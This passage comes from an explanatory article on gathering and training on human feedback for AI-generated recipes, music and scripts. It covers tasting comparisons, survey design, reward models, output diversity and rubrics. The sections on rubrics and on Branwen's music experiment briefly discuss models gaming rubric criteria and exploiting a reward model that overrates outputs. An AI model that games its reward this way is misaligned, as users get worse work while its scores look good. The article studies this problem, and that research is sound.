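Comparing each soup only with the one before it also lets errors build up. Suppose people say how big each difference is, with a typical error of 1 point. The estimated gap between the first soup and the tenth is the sum of nine differences, so if the errors are independent, it is typically off by 3 points. If people had compared every soup with the same reference, the typical error for any pair would be about 1.4 points. A Gaussian process reduces the problem by also using the scores of similar recipes.

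Reusing soups loses its advantage when they are quick to make. If a soup took 5 minutes to make and each comparison took 40, the cook could fit in nine comparisons using new pairs, or ten by comparing each new soup with the previous one. Using new pairs would mean one fewer comparison but would cover 18 soups instead of 11.

Erarslan and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations where a program replaced the taster. When only evaluation was costly, new pairs did slightly better than the other methods. When production and evaluation costs were equal, comparing each candidate with the previous one was consistently best. When production cost far more, comparing each candidate with the previous five clearly helped, and new pairs did worst.

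### Letting tasters say "the same"

The algorithm that Erarslan and colleagues developed is for cases where the costs are similar and only the last candidate is still fresh enough to compare. After each comparison, the taster says that the new one is better, that the old one is better or that they are the same. The algorithm assumes that people notice a difference only if it exceeds a threshold γ, the just-noticeable difference. If Δ is how much better the new candidate really is and s is the amount of noise in the taster's perception, then

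P(new is better) = Φ((Δ − γ)/s)

P(old is better) = Φ((−Δ − γ)/s),

and the remaining probability goes to "the same".

If γ and s are both 1 point, a taster comparing two equally good soups will say "the same" 68% of the time and pick each soup 16% of the time. If the new soup is 2 points better, the taster will prefer it 84% of the time, say "the same" 16% of the time and almost never prefer the old one.

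The threshold also affects which soup to cook next. Cooking a soup that nobody can tell from the last one, or one that is obviously terrible, wastes 40 minutes because the taster's answer is predictable. The algorithm therefore favours soups whose predicted difference from the last one is about γ.

The researchers tested this on seven standard mathematical functions, with a threshold at which 10% to 35% of random pairs would seem the same to a simulated taster. After 30 steps, their method had the lowest average error on all seven. On one function, it also ordered random pairs correctly 90% of the time, compared with 82% for the same method without the threshold and 69% for a leading rival that forces a choice. The rival did better when the simulated taster could always tell the candidates apart. Their method's advantage may be smaller with people, because the simulated tasters behaved exactly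 as the algorithm assumes, except in a further test with a different kind of noise.

### A trial with meat substitutes

Erarslan and colleagues also tried the method on an extruder, a machine that uses heat and rotating screws to turn wet protein powder into a fibrous material like meat. Three operators, ranging from novice to expert, looked for the best temperature, water flow and screw speed for a mix of pea and hemp protein. New settings take 5 to 10 minutes to affect the product, and judging a sample takes about as long. Samples also have to be judged warm, so operators can usually compare a new sample fairly only with the one just before it.

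Another operator had made 15 samples in advance and frozen them. Each of the three operators compared these after reheating, then made 15 more with settings the algorithm chose. They said "the same" only two to four times each. All three were satisfied with the final product. They then made one to four attempts to beat it with their own settings, and none of them preferred the result. Their final settings differed because they wanted different things from the product.

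The trial shows that the method works under real conditions, but not that it works better than another method, since the researchers tested no alternative. A few attempts by hand are a weak test when there are three settings to adjust. The operators ran the machine themselves and probably knew which sample the algorithm had recommended, and this may have influenced their judgment. The model also assumes that the same settings always give the same product and that the order of tasting doesn't matter, both of which are doubtful for home-made soup.

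### Spoilage and palate fatigue

Comparing each soup with all the earlier ones gave the most information in the 480-minute example, but by the time the eighth soup is ready, the first is more than six hours old. Lentil soup thickens as it stands, so the comparison would partly reflect age. Freezing or reheating adds what Erarslan and colleagues call a retrieval cost. If reheating adds five minutes to every comparison, only six soups and 15 comparisons fit into the day. Comparing each new soup with just the previous two is a reasonable compromise. It allows nine soups and 15 comparisons in 435 minutes, and no soup has to be kept for as long as two hours.

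Nine soups are too many for one person to taste fairly in a day. In *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings* (Yoon, Kwak and colleagues, 2023), 287 Korean women tried vegan ramen in a laboratory or at home. In the laboratory, one brand averaged 7.3 out of 9 when people tasted it first and 5.4 when they tasted it fifth. Likely reasons are tired palates, boredom with the flavour and comparison with the earlier bowls. At home, where people ate one bowl a day, the order made no significant difference. But the 5.4 average comes from only about nine people, and an almond drink in the same study scored highest in the laboratory when people tasted it last.

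A larger study found much smaller effects. Torrico, Jirangrat and colleagues (2018), in *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability*, gave 540 people three grape juices, with 90 people assigned to each of the six possible orders. They looked for contrast, where a good juice makes the next one seem worse, and convergence, where the juices seem more alike. On a nine-point scale, the previous juice changed the taste score by an estimated 0.1 points or less, which was not statistically significant. A soup with cumin, garlic and lemon is probably closer to ramen than to grape juice, so planning for the larger effect is safer.

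According to Yoon and colleagues, researchers usually recommend five or six samples per laboratory session and one or two for a test at home. *Enhancing the Nutritional Value and Sensory Quality of Traditional Saudi Kleija*, a study of a pastry, used seven. Tasters had water, unsalted crackers and a two-minute break between samples, and a five-minute rest after the fourth. Our cook could split the nine soups over two days and serve the same reference soup on both. For each comparison, the cook should toss a coin to decide which soup to taste first. If the new soup always comes second, any effect of tasting order will look like a difference between the recipes.

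### What to ask home cooks, and when

Most people who get a soup recipe from an AI system will cook it once, on an evening they choose. The developer can't ask them for much, so I would keep the form short enough to fill in before clearing the table. The questions also have to arrive at the right moment, and Google's experience suggests asking during or just after the meal. If someone starts a 50-minute recipe at six, it would be sensible to send a message at about half past seven and one reminder the next morning.

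| When | Question | Answers to tap |
|---|---|---|
| Evening of the meal | Did you cook it? | Yes; not yet; decided not to |
| Evening of the meal | What did you change? | Nothing; swapped an ingredient; left something out; changed a time or an amount |
| Evening of the meal | What went wrong? | Nothing; lentils stayed hard; too thick or thin; took longer than stated; too salty; something else |
| Evening of the meal | How did it compare with your usual lentil soup? | Worse; about the same; better; I don't have a usual one |
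| Evening of the meal | Would you cook it again? | Yes, as written; yes, with changes; no |
| A month later | Have you cooked it again? | Yes; no |

People who decide not to cook the soup can skip the remaining questions, but their answer still shows how appealing the recipe looked. The soup they usually make serves as the control, like the control cookie, although it varies between households. "Would you cook it again?" covers taste, effort and cost. People may say yes out of politeness, so they are asked a month later whether they did cook it again.

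To compare two recipes, the developer can ask a household to cook both on separate evenings in the same week, then ask which one they would rather have again. The developer should randomize the order. If a household will cook only one recipe, the developer should assign it at random, as Planorama did with plans.

An optimiser can use written comments as well. In *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads all of a person's comments and uses them to judge pairs of results that the person never compared. A Gaussian process learns from those judgements and helps choose what to try next. If a cook writes "too thick, and I'd accept less flavour if it were quicker", the language model can apply that comment to every soup made so far.

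In ten test problems, including car design and room temperature, one written message per round worked at least as well as 8 to 16 comparisons, mostly in the early rounds. But the same language model took the place of a real person, working from a written description of the goal. Home cooks are often less sure of what they want and describe it less clearly, so their comments will probably be worth fewer comparisons.

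### Telling a bad recipe from bad execution

Christopher Kimball, the founder of *Cook's Illustrated* magazine, tells a story on the website of radio station KIOS about a man who made a chicken recipe with shrimp because he had no chicken in the house. The man cooked the shrimp for 40 minutes, then complained that the recipe was the worst he had ever made.

His complaint is fair feedback on the shrimp, and the developer should store it as that. Google's team did this when they recorded the chefs' edited recipes instead of Vizier's suggestions. But the developer should also keep the original recipe, because they can learn about it from the changes that many cooks make. Kimball says that recipe writing is mostly about what the person at home will do to the recipe. If one cook in three takes the lentils off the heat too early, the instructions need revising even if every step is correct.

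With several reports, it is usually possible to tell whether the recipe or the cook was at fault. Suppose that one recipe in five gives too short a cooking time, and that 70% of cooks who follow such a recipe end up with hard lentils. With a sound recipe, 10% do, through their own mistakes. After a single report of hard lentils, the chance that the recipe is at fault rises from 20% to 64%. If three of four cooks report hard lentils, the chance is 97%, and if only one of four does, it is 6%. These figures assume that cooks make mistakes independently and that those with hard lentils are no more likely to reply than the others.

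If the reports are still unclear, the developer can pay an experienced cook to follow the recipe exactly. If the soup fails again, the recipe is probably wrong. If it succeeds, the wording probably needs to change, for example from "simmer for 25 minutes" to "simmer until a lentil squashes easily, about 25 minutes". The developer can also ask home cooks how long the lentils took and use their answers to correct the time.

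It is better to analyse reports from cooks who changed the recipe separately than to discard them. Experienced cooks may adjust recipes more often, so discarding their reports could leave mostly beginners. It is also better to use each cook's results with other recipes to allow for skill, much as Planorama did with its users.

### Music and things people build

Unlike soup, an AI-generated song takes more work to judge than to make. People have to hear it in sequence and can't skim it as they would a recipe, so comparing two three-minute songs takes at least six minutes. Because songs are easy to generate, it is sensible to use two new ones for each comparison. Recordings don't spoil, and listeners can replay them, but listeners still get tired, and the second song is fresher in their memory. The coin toss and the breaks are therefore as useful here as they are with soup.

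Researchers often save time by playing excerpts. For *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), Grötschla, Solak and colleagues collected 15,600 comparisons from more than 2,500 people. In half of the comparisons, people chose the clip they preferred, and in the other half, the clip that better matched a description. The clips were instrumental and ten seconds long, so a comparison took about 20 seconds of listening instead of six minutes. Songs from the commercial services Suno and Udio beat a collection of existing music.

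Listeners can notice poor sound or the wrong instrument in ten seconds, but they can't find out whether a song develops or whether the chorus is tiresome by the third time. The researchers also used the ten seconds with the highest average energy from the longer tracks, including those from Suno and Udio. This may have helped those tracks, since many of the other models were designed to produce short clips. Short clips are fine for discarding bad songs, but the remaining songs need at least one full hearing, and an alarm clock tune needs to be tried every morning for a week.

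If the AI system produces sheet music instead of a recording, or a plan for a bookshelf, producing each result takes a lot of work again, because musicians have to rehearse the music or someone has to build the shelf. Unlike food, recordings of the performances and finished bookshelves last, so each new one can be compared with all the earlier ones. The developer should also ask the players or the builder what they changed and what went wrong, since a shelf may wobble because of a flaw in the plan or a mistake by the builder.

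## Training on the feedback while keeping variety and differences in taste

After collecting choices, comments and outcome reports about soups, a developer would normally fit one reward model to all of them and train the language model to score highly on it. This works well when people agree, but when tastes differ, the language model drifts towards whatever the average judge picks, and harder training makes other soups rarer in its output.

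### One score for cooks who disagree about chilli

Suppose 60% of cooks like chilli and 40% hate it. Each cook tastes two soups, identical except that one contains chilli, and picks the one they prefer. The chilli soup wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula scores it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher.

Training then maximises the score minus the penalty for drifting from the original model. As Skobelev, Fithian and Han explain in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the best possible model under this rule gives each output a probability proportional to

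ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where ρ is the original model's probability, r is the score and β is the weight of the penalty. If the original model put chilli in half its soups, the trained model behaves as follows.

| Weight of the penalty (β) | Soups with chilli | Cooks who get a soup they like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |

At a β of 0.1, a 60–40 split in taste becomes a 98–2 split in soups. The last column shows that always adding chilli pleases the most people if each cook gets one recipe and the model knows nothing about them, so the 98–2 split isn't simply a mistake.

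This policy is no longer the best if the situation changes slightly. A cook who sees two recipes would be better off with one spicy and one mild. And if the chilli haters suffer three times as much as the chilli lovers gain, the mild soup is better on average. Training on how strongly people say they prefer each soup would correctly favour the mild one, but would then serve it to everyone, because it still produces a single score.

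### Why familiar answers win ties

Outputs can narrow even when nobody disagrees. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that feels familiar, and that this preference decides between answers of equal merit. They call it typicality bias and write the reward as

r(x, y) = true quality + α log ρ(y|x) + noise.

The original model has learned from an enormous amount of text, so the probability it assigns to an answer roughly measures how conventional the answer is. If α is above zero, conventional answers earn extra reward.

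To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so any difference in rated helpfulness had to come from something else. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one model to measure familiarity and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. This is clear evidence that raters liked the more predictable answer, but weaker evidence that they liked it because it was predictable, since a clearly written answer is both easier to predict and more helpful.

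Training magnifies the bias. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the original ones raised to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose the original model flavours its lentil soup with cumin 50% of the time, lemon 30% and coconut 20%, and all three are equally good. If α is twice β, the power is 3, and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. The HelpSteer estimates can't be used directly in this formula, because they use the average log-probability per word fragment and the formula uses the total. More votes won't help, because the extra voters have the same bias.

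### How alike the answers are

The best-known evidence that chatbots repeat themselves comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), in which 25 models each answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The researchers measured how similar the answers were using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A similarity of 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

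A similarity of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks beside the score of about 0.1 for answers to unrelated requests, because two answers to the same request already share a subject, a length and a tone. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these did, so some extra similarity remains, though much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

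Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the original study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers had seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. An AI model labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models and found a river in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%, so there is no second large group. The researchers don't dispute that most answers use the same metaphor, but they show that time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

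Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. A hundred people might well overuse the river as a metaphor for time too, since it is one of the oldest. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that most of the answers they paid for came from chatbots.

### Which stage of training removes the variety

To tell whether human feedback made models alike, researchers need to compare the same model before and after each stage of training, because comparing finished models can't show this. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, whose developers publish the intermediate versions, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They generated 16 answers per request on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The versions of Olmo 3 include Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers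 directly.

| Stage | Change in variety, Think | Change in variety, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 points | −38 points |
| Direct Preference Optimization on pairs | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | +4 | −5 |
| Left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Variety is measured on a scale where the original model scores 100. Most of the loss came from training on example answers, before any training on comparisons of two outputs. Think's examples came from only two teacher models, which probably explains its steep fall. Training on pairs did more damage to Instruct, where it caused about a third of the loss. A developer whose model keeps writing the same red lentil soup recipe should therefore check the example answers as well as the votes.

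For each story prompt, the original model's 16 stories were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, and the trained models' were as varied as about 2.6. But an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The original model was easy to beat because it had never learned to follow requests, but few users would accept its weaker stories to get the variety back. The trained models also used a wider range of words while telling more similar stories, so the loss of variety would not have shown up in a count of distinct phrases.

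Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on a set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Before worrying about a drop in variety among soup recipes, a developer should remove the ones that don't work from both sets.

Imitation can also restore variety if the examples come from enough people. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two independent answers match. If 60% of soups have chilli, two random soups match on chilli with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model always adds chilli, its soups always match, which is 1.9 times as often as they should. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on enough real people's answers, all four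 came close to 1. On programming tasks, some models started with too much variety, and training corrected that too.

This method needs a record of what many different people wrote, such as thousands of home cooks' own recipes. It copies the quality of that writing as well as its variety. The researchers also point out that preference training narrows the range of outputs however many preferences a developer collects.

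### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt rather than the model. Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, asks for several answers with a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They reason that a model asked for one joke will most typically give the most typical joke, but its most typical reply to a request for a spread of jokes will contain different ones. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly, and human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%.

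The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers and found it no better overall. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities, while a small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities. But asking for a list matters. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to choose evenly among options, one call at a time, more than 94% of calls gave the same option.

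Rewording a request for a single answer adds less variety than it seems to. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety across all the models nearly tripled. The most common idea's share of the answers that the AI labeller could classify also fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made at the time of use can't fix the problem alone. They tested this by switching off the model's reasoning, which is a much narrower intervention than asking for five soups.

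A list of answers suits someone choosing a recipe on a screen. It is less useful for songs, which people can't skim, and it doesn't improve the answers.

### Training on musical taste

Music was an early test of whether human choices could improve a creative model. Between November 2019 and January 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen used the code that Ziegler and colleagues had released to train GPT-2, an early language model, on tunes in a text notation called ABC. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Branwen's account, describes 23 rounds of comparing tunes and retraining, with about 7,400 ratings in all.

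In a final blind test, the trained model's tunes won 93 of 210 comparisons with the untrained model's, or 44% (the page gives 46%). Two equally good models could produce that result by chance, but a large improvement would almost certainly have shown up. Branwen did notice less repetition in the trained model's tunes.

One fault in the setup shows how an automatic check can ruin training. The code gave a reward of −1 to any text without a full stop near the beginning, which is reasonable for English prose. But tunes in ABC notation rarely contain full stops, so every tune got −1, and the model could learn nothing until Branwen found and removed the rule.

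Branwen mainly blames the small number of ratings, since Ziegler and colleagues had used up to 60,000 for some tasks. Tunes that sounded bad could also easily get high scores from the reward model. Disagreement between raters can't explain the failure, because Branwen seems to have done all the rating.

Branwen proposed two ways to use ratings better. One is to have the reward model learn the ranking implied by all the comparisons, instead of treating each pair separately. This makes sense because beating a tune that has beaten ten others is stronger evidence of quality than beating one that has lost every comparison. The other is to drop the second model and adjust the tune itself, step by step, to raise its predicted score. This would save much computing, but it would search even more directly for tunes the reward model overrates. Branwen's reward model already overrated some of the trained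 model's tunes, so this method would probably have made things worse.

Google DeepMind later tried with about 40 times as many comparisons. For *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), users of a public demo typed a description, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one. The team did not tell users what to listen for, and kept only the 300,000 choices made by people who had played both clips.

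The reward model trained on these choices predicted new ones only 60% of the time. The researchers did no better when they judged 156 of the pairs themselves, agreeing with the users 60% of the time. Still, listeners preferred the music of the model trained on users' choices to the original model's in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. A reward model that is right only slightly more often than chance can still be useful if its correct guesses push training in the same direction and its errors push in different ones, because the errors mostly cancel out over thousands of guesses.

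Cideron and colleagues also trained a model without the users' choices, using one automatic score for how well the music matched the description and another, learned from ratings, for sound quality. Listeners preferred this model to the original 83% of the time. Another version was trained on both scores and then on users' choices, an order that matches the advice to check what can be checked before asking people about the rest. It worked best, beating every other version in more than 62% of comparisons.

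The experiments differ in too many ways to show that 300,000 comparisons are enough and 7,400 are not. DeepMind also started with a much better music model. Grötschla and colleagues' comparisons are more recent, but they don't test whether such choices can improve a music system. Training on 300,000 choices in MusicRL produced music that listeners like more on average. With agreement at 60%, many of the people who made those choices presumably wanted something else.

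### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric can supply the reward for training, but only while it gives different answers different scores. In the usual method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a request, and each answer's training signal is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a rubric gives two points for leaving out nuts. Once all eight soups in a group leave them out, the criterion adds two points to every reward and to the average, so it cancels out when the average is subtracted from each reward. A rubric that has ten useful criteria early in training may have three later.

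Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, replace criteria as they stop being useful. Their method runs during training:

1. The model writes eight answers to a request, and an AI judge scores them on every criterion.
2. The system finds the criteria on which all eight got full marks.
3. A second AI model compares the answers and writes up to three replacements, aimed at differences that the remaining criteria miss.
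4. The judge scores the same eight answers on the new criteria, and the model learns from the combined scores.

Criteria stay the same if they still separate the answers or if every answer fails them. In one example, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained the required elements, so that criterion was replaced with one about whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script kept full marks, while another got zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which explained none of the supernatural events.

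The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write video scripts and tested it on 596 new requests. GPT-5.4 scored the scripts on twelve fixed measures. The model scored 63.7 out of 100 before training, 72.0 after training with fixed rubrics for each request, and 75.8 with changing ones. Replacement criteria that described a flaw worked better than those that described a virtue, which reached 74.0. With a criterion such as "the ending leaves earlier events unexplained", the writer can choose how to avoid the flaw.

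GPT-5.4 also wrote the rubrics, so the final scores could partly reflect its own taste. Tian and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 compare the scripts, and it also favoured those from the changing rubrics. Five doctoral students in computer science then compared 60 pairs without knowing which script was which. The majority chose the script from the changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the other in 13, with nine undecided. This is good evidence that people notice the improvement, though none of the judges took part as a screenwriter or a viewer of the finished video. On two broader writing tests, the gains over fixed rubrics were small, for example from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10.

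### Whether rubrics reward box-ticking

Critics can fairly object that a rubric brings back the simple score that open-ended tasks were supposed to do without. Somebody still has to list what makes an answer good, and a dull recipe can satisfy the list, as the one for warmed tinned lentils did. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete rubric allows this.

They reply that a changing rubric stops awarding points for a criterion once every answer meets it, and adds criteria for what is still wrong. This works to some extent, since the new criteria separated previously tied scripts in 78% of cases. Tian and colleagues also followed up criteria that had exposed a weakness. All eight scripts later got full marks again on about a quarter of these, so the model did not immediately find a way around every one. The students' verdicts matter most, because a model that had only learned to score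 well on the rubric should not have won 38 pairs to 13 with people who never saw it.

The reply doesn't cover faults that the AI models can't detect. Comparing eight written recipes won't reveal that the soup tastes flat, and a judge that guesses at taste, as most did in WritingPreferenceBench, will write criteria that reflect its guesses. The developer can add criteria from outcome reports, such as "tells the cook how to check that the lentils are soft". Retiring criteria also has a risk. The scripts mostly kept meeting the old requirements after those stopped earning points, but a recipe for someone with a nut allergy has to meet that requirement every time, so the allergy check should stay outside the rubric.

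Rubrics that change don't protect variety either. The criteria allow different answers but don't reward the model for producing them. The final test used one script per request, so it couldn't show whether eight scripts for the same request had become more alike.

### Rewarding variety within a group

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, add that reward directly. As in GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each request. The system pairs them at random, and an AI judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times. Otherwise, the system treats the pair as a tie and doesn't train on it. Longer winning answers get a smaller reward, to discourage padding.

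The variety reward comes from an embedding model. It measures how far each answer lies from the centre of a small group, then rescales the distances so that the most typical answer gets 0 and the most unusual gets 1. If all the answers are nearly the same, nobody gets anything. The total is

reward for winning or losing + λ × variety reward,

where λ sets how much variety counts. Say a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the winners are equally long. With λ at 0.8, an unusual winner gets 1.8, a typical winner gets 1 and an unusual loser gets −0.2. A coconut lentil soup that beats its rival would thus earn more than the usual cumin soup that beats its own. If λ were above 2, the strangest losing soup would outscore a good ordinary one.

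The researchers trained three small models to play characters in conversation and counted how many clusters of meaning the answers to one request formed.

| Model | Before this training | Ordinary GRPO | Pairs plus variety reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The new method produced about 30% more clusters than GRPO on average, but all three models were still less varied after training than before. On the largest model, it scored slightly higher than GRPO for staying in character, but general answer quality was lower than without the variety reward.

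When Cao and colleagues kept the variety reward but replaced the paired comparisons with ordinary scores, the number of clusters jumped to 7.7 and the score for staying in character fell from 4.99 to 4.22. Variety is easy to get if the model doesn't have to stay in character. All of these scores are automatic, and the paper leaves human assessment to later work, so nobody has yet shown that users would notice the extra variety or like it.

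A related approach trains the model to produce different kinds of answer on command. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a method, MoDA, that does this with explicit labels, each standing for one kind of answer. A recipe site could then request one soup under each label and show the cook all of them.

Variety doesn't help the cooks in the chilli example without some way of choosing which soup each cook gets. If half the soups have chilli and each cook gets one at random, only 50% get a soup they like, compared with 60% when every soup has chilli. To do better than 60%, the system has to find out whether the cook who is asking likes chilli.

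### Reward models for people and groups

The simplest way to keep differences in taste when training on feedback is to record who made each choice. Suppose chilli lovers choose the chilli soup 95% of the time and chilli haters choose it 5% of the time. Pooling their choices makes these strong opposing preferences look like one weak preference for chilli, which wins 59% of the comparisons and leads by 0.36 points. With a separate reward model for each group, the chilli soup scores 2.9 points ahead for the lovers and 2.9 points behind for the haters.

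In a talk reported in AI Engineer's *Ending AI Slop* (2026), Thais Castello Branco, founder of the data company Taste Labs, argues that legitimate differences look like errors when developers pool people's preferences without context. A design halfway between two styles may please nobody. She proposes attaching a description of the person's tastes to each preference. Reviewers would investigate disagreements about whether a heading lines up, and keep disagreements about style. Taste Labs sells this kind of data, and the talk presents no trained model, but the distinction between the two kinds of disagreement is sound.

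Existing reward models seem to have trouble where tastes differ. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 people's judgements of each answer or pair, 31,250 in all, and found that reward models and AI judges tracked the average human rating less well when people disagreed. They also did worse among answers of similar quality, though partly because any measure looks worse when the differences it has to detect are small.

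A separate model for every person would need far too much data. Five thousand comparisons from 1,000 cooks is five each, and Branwen's 7,400 ratings were too few for one listener. A more practical design shares most of the reward and personalises a small part:

reward for cook u = shared score + w(u) × chilli + v(u) × lemon + ...

Feedback from everyone trains the shared score to favour soups with clear instructions and soft lentils. The weights w(u) and v(u) record how much this cook likes each flavour, and the developer can estimate them roughly from a handful of answers. For a new cook, the developer can start with the average weights of a similar group and adjust them.

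Groups are easier to learn about than individuals but harder to define, and it is safer to define them by what people choose than by where they live. Google's Pittsburgh and California cookies may have differed for reasons other than local taste, such as the ovens, so a developer who grouped cooks by city could end up tailoring recipes to the equipment instead of to people's preferences.

Even a system built for individuals can drift back towards the majority's preferences. *Group Preference Collapse in Personalized Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures this in models that answer questions about particular users' preferences, using a score on which lower is better. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.34 with ordinary training of the whole model and 0.12 with PrefMoE, a method that trains only a small part of it. The score improved for both rare and common preferences. It is computed automatically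 and is separate from whether the model got each user's preference right, so it doesn't measure user satisfaction.

The questions a model asks about people's tastes can also lose their variety. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning had to find out what eight users wanted from help with a medical reasoning task. It asked all eight the same three questions, about hands-on checking, storytelling and preventing errors, including a researcher who wanted rigour and citations. The model had learned which questions were useful on average and never adapted to the answers.

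For lentil soup, a developer can write the most useful question by hand. "Hot or mild?" takes one tap to answer, and in the chilli example the answer is enough to give every cook a soup they like. The answer should apply only to that meal and not be stored as a permanent preference, because a cook who loves chilli may be cooking for a child. Cooking times should stay in the shared part of the reward, because the time green lentils need doesn't depend on the cook's preferences.

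## Testing a feedback design before relying on it

Before training on thousands of choices between recipes, a developer can run a pilot to test whether the choices measure what they appear to measure. Six checks cover most of what can go wrong.

| Check | Procedure | Sign of failure | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Show people the same pair a few days later, with their first answer hidden | They often switch | The question |
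| Swap the order | Show each pair in both orders, to half the people each | Coming first helps a recipe more than being better does | The layout, or the number of pairs per session |
| Look for cycles | Compare three or more outputs in every pairing | No set of scores fits the votes | Which people and requests share a score |
| Compare formats at equal minutes | Give each format the same amount of people's time | Another format predicts later results better | The format |
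| Find out who did not answer | Follow up a random sample of silent users | Their answers differ from the others' | The timing, or the people asked |
| Predict held-out outcome reports | Have people cook both recipes in a pair | The feedback picks the better soup hardly more often than a coin would | The people, the question or the aim |

### How many comparisons to collect

Suppose readers really prefer a new soup recipe to the old one 55% of the time. To tell this from an even split, the developer needs about

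n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

comparisons, where p is the true win rate. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For p = 0.55, the formula gives (0.980 + 0.418)² / 0.0025, or about 780 comparisons. A 60% win rate takes 194 and a 70% win rate only 47.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties in its analysis and treats this as the best case. If three in ten comparisons end in a tie, it takes about 1,100 comparisons to get 780 decisive answers. Ten answers from each of 78 people also provide less information than one answer from each of 780 people. Failing to find a difference between two soups doesn't show that they are equally good. According to *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science*, a test of similarity needs twice as many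 assessors as a test of difference.

### Asking the same person again

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared AI answers that drew on saved facts about them with answers that didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". With so few pairs, that difference could be chance, but the researchers kept only the strong preferences for their reward model.

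The retest rate limits how accurately any reward model can predict people's choices. If each answer matches a person's settled preference with probability q, and mistakes are independent, two answers to the same question agree q² + (1 − q)² of the time. If the retest rate is 68%, q is 0.8, so even a perfect reward model would predict only 80% of new choices. A developer whose model already predicts 78% should improve the question, because a better model could add at most two percentage points.

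In Zhao and colleagues' painting study, experts gave the same answer both times for 78% to 93% of repeated pairs. Some may have remembered their first answers, because a pair could reappear after as few as ten others. Waiting a few days before repeating a pair reduces that risk.

People change their answers for different reasons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators have no preference to report. In one public dataset, the same person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 large inconsistencies like this and attributed 25 to having no real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot, though these labels depend on their own reading of each case. Still, the developer should follow their advice to drop questions that nobody has a view on and rewrite those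 where people waver between reasonable criteria. For example, "Which would you cook on a weeknight?" leaves less room for wavering than "Which is better?"

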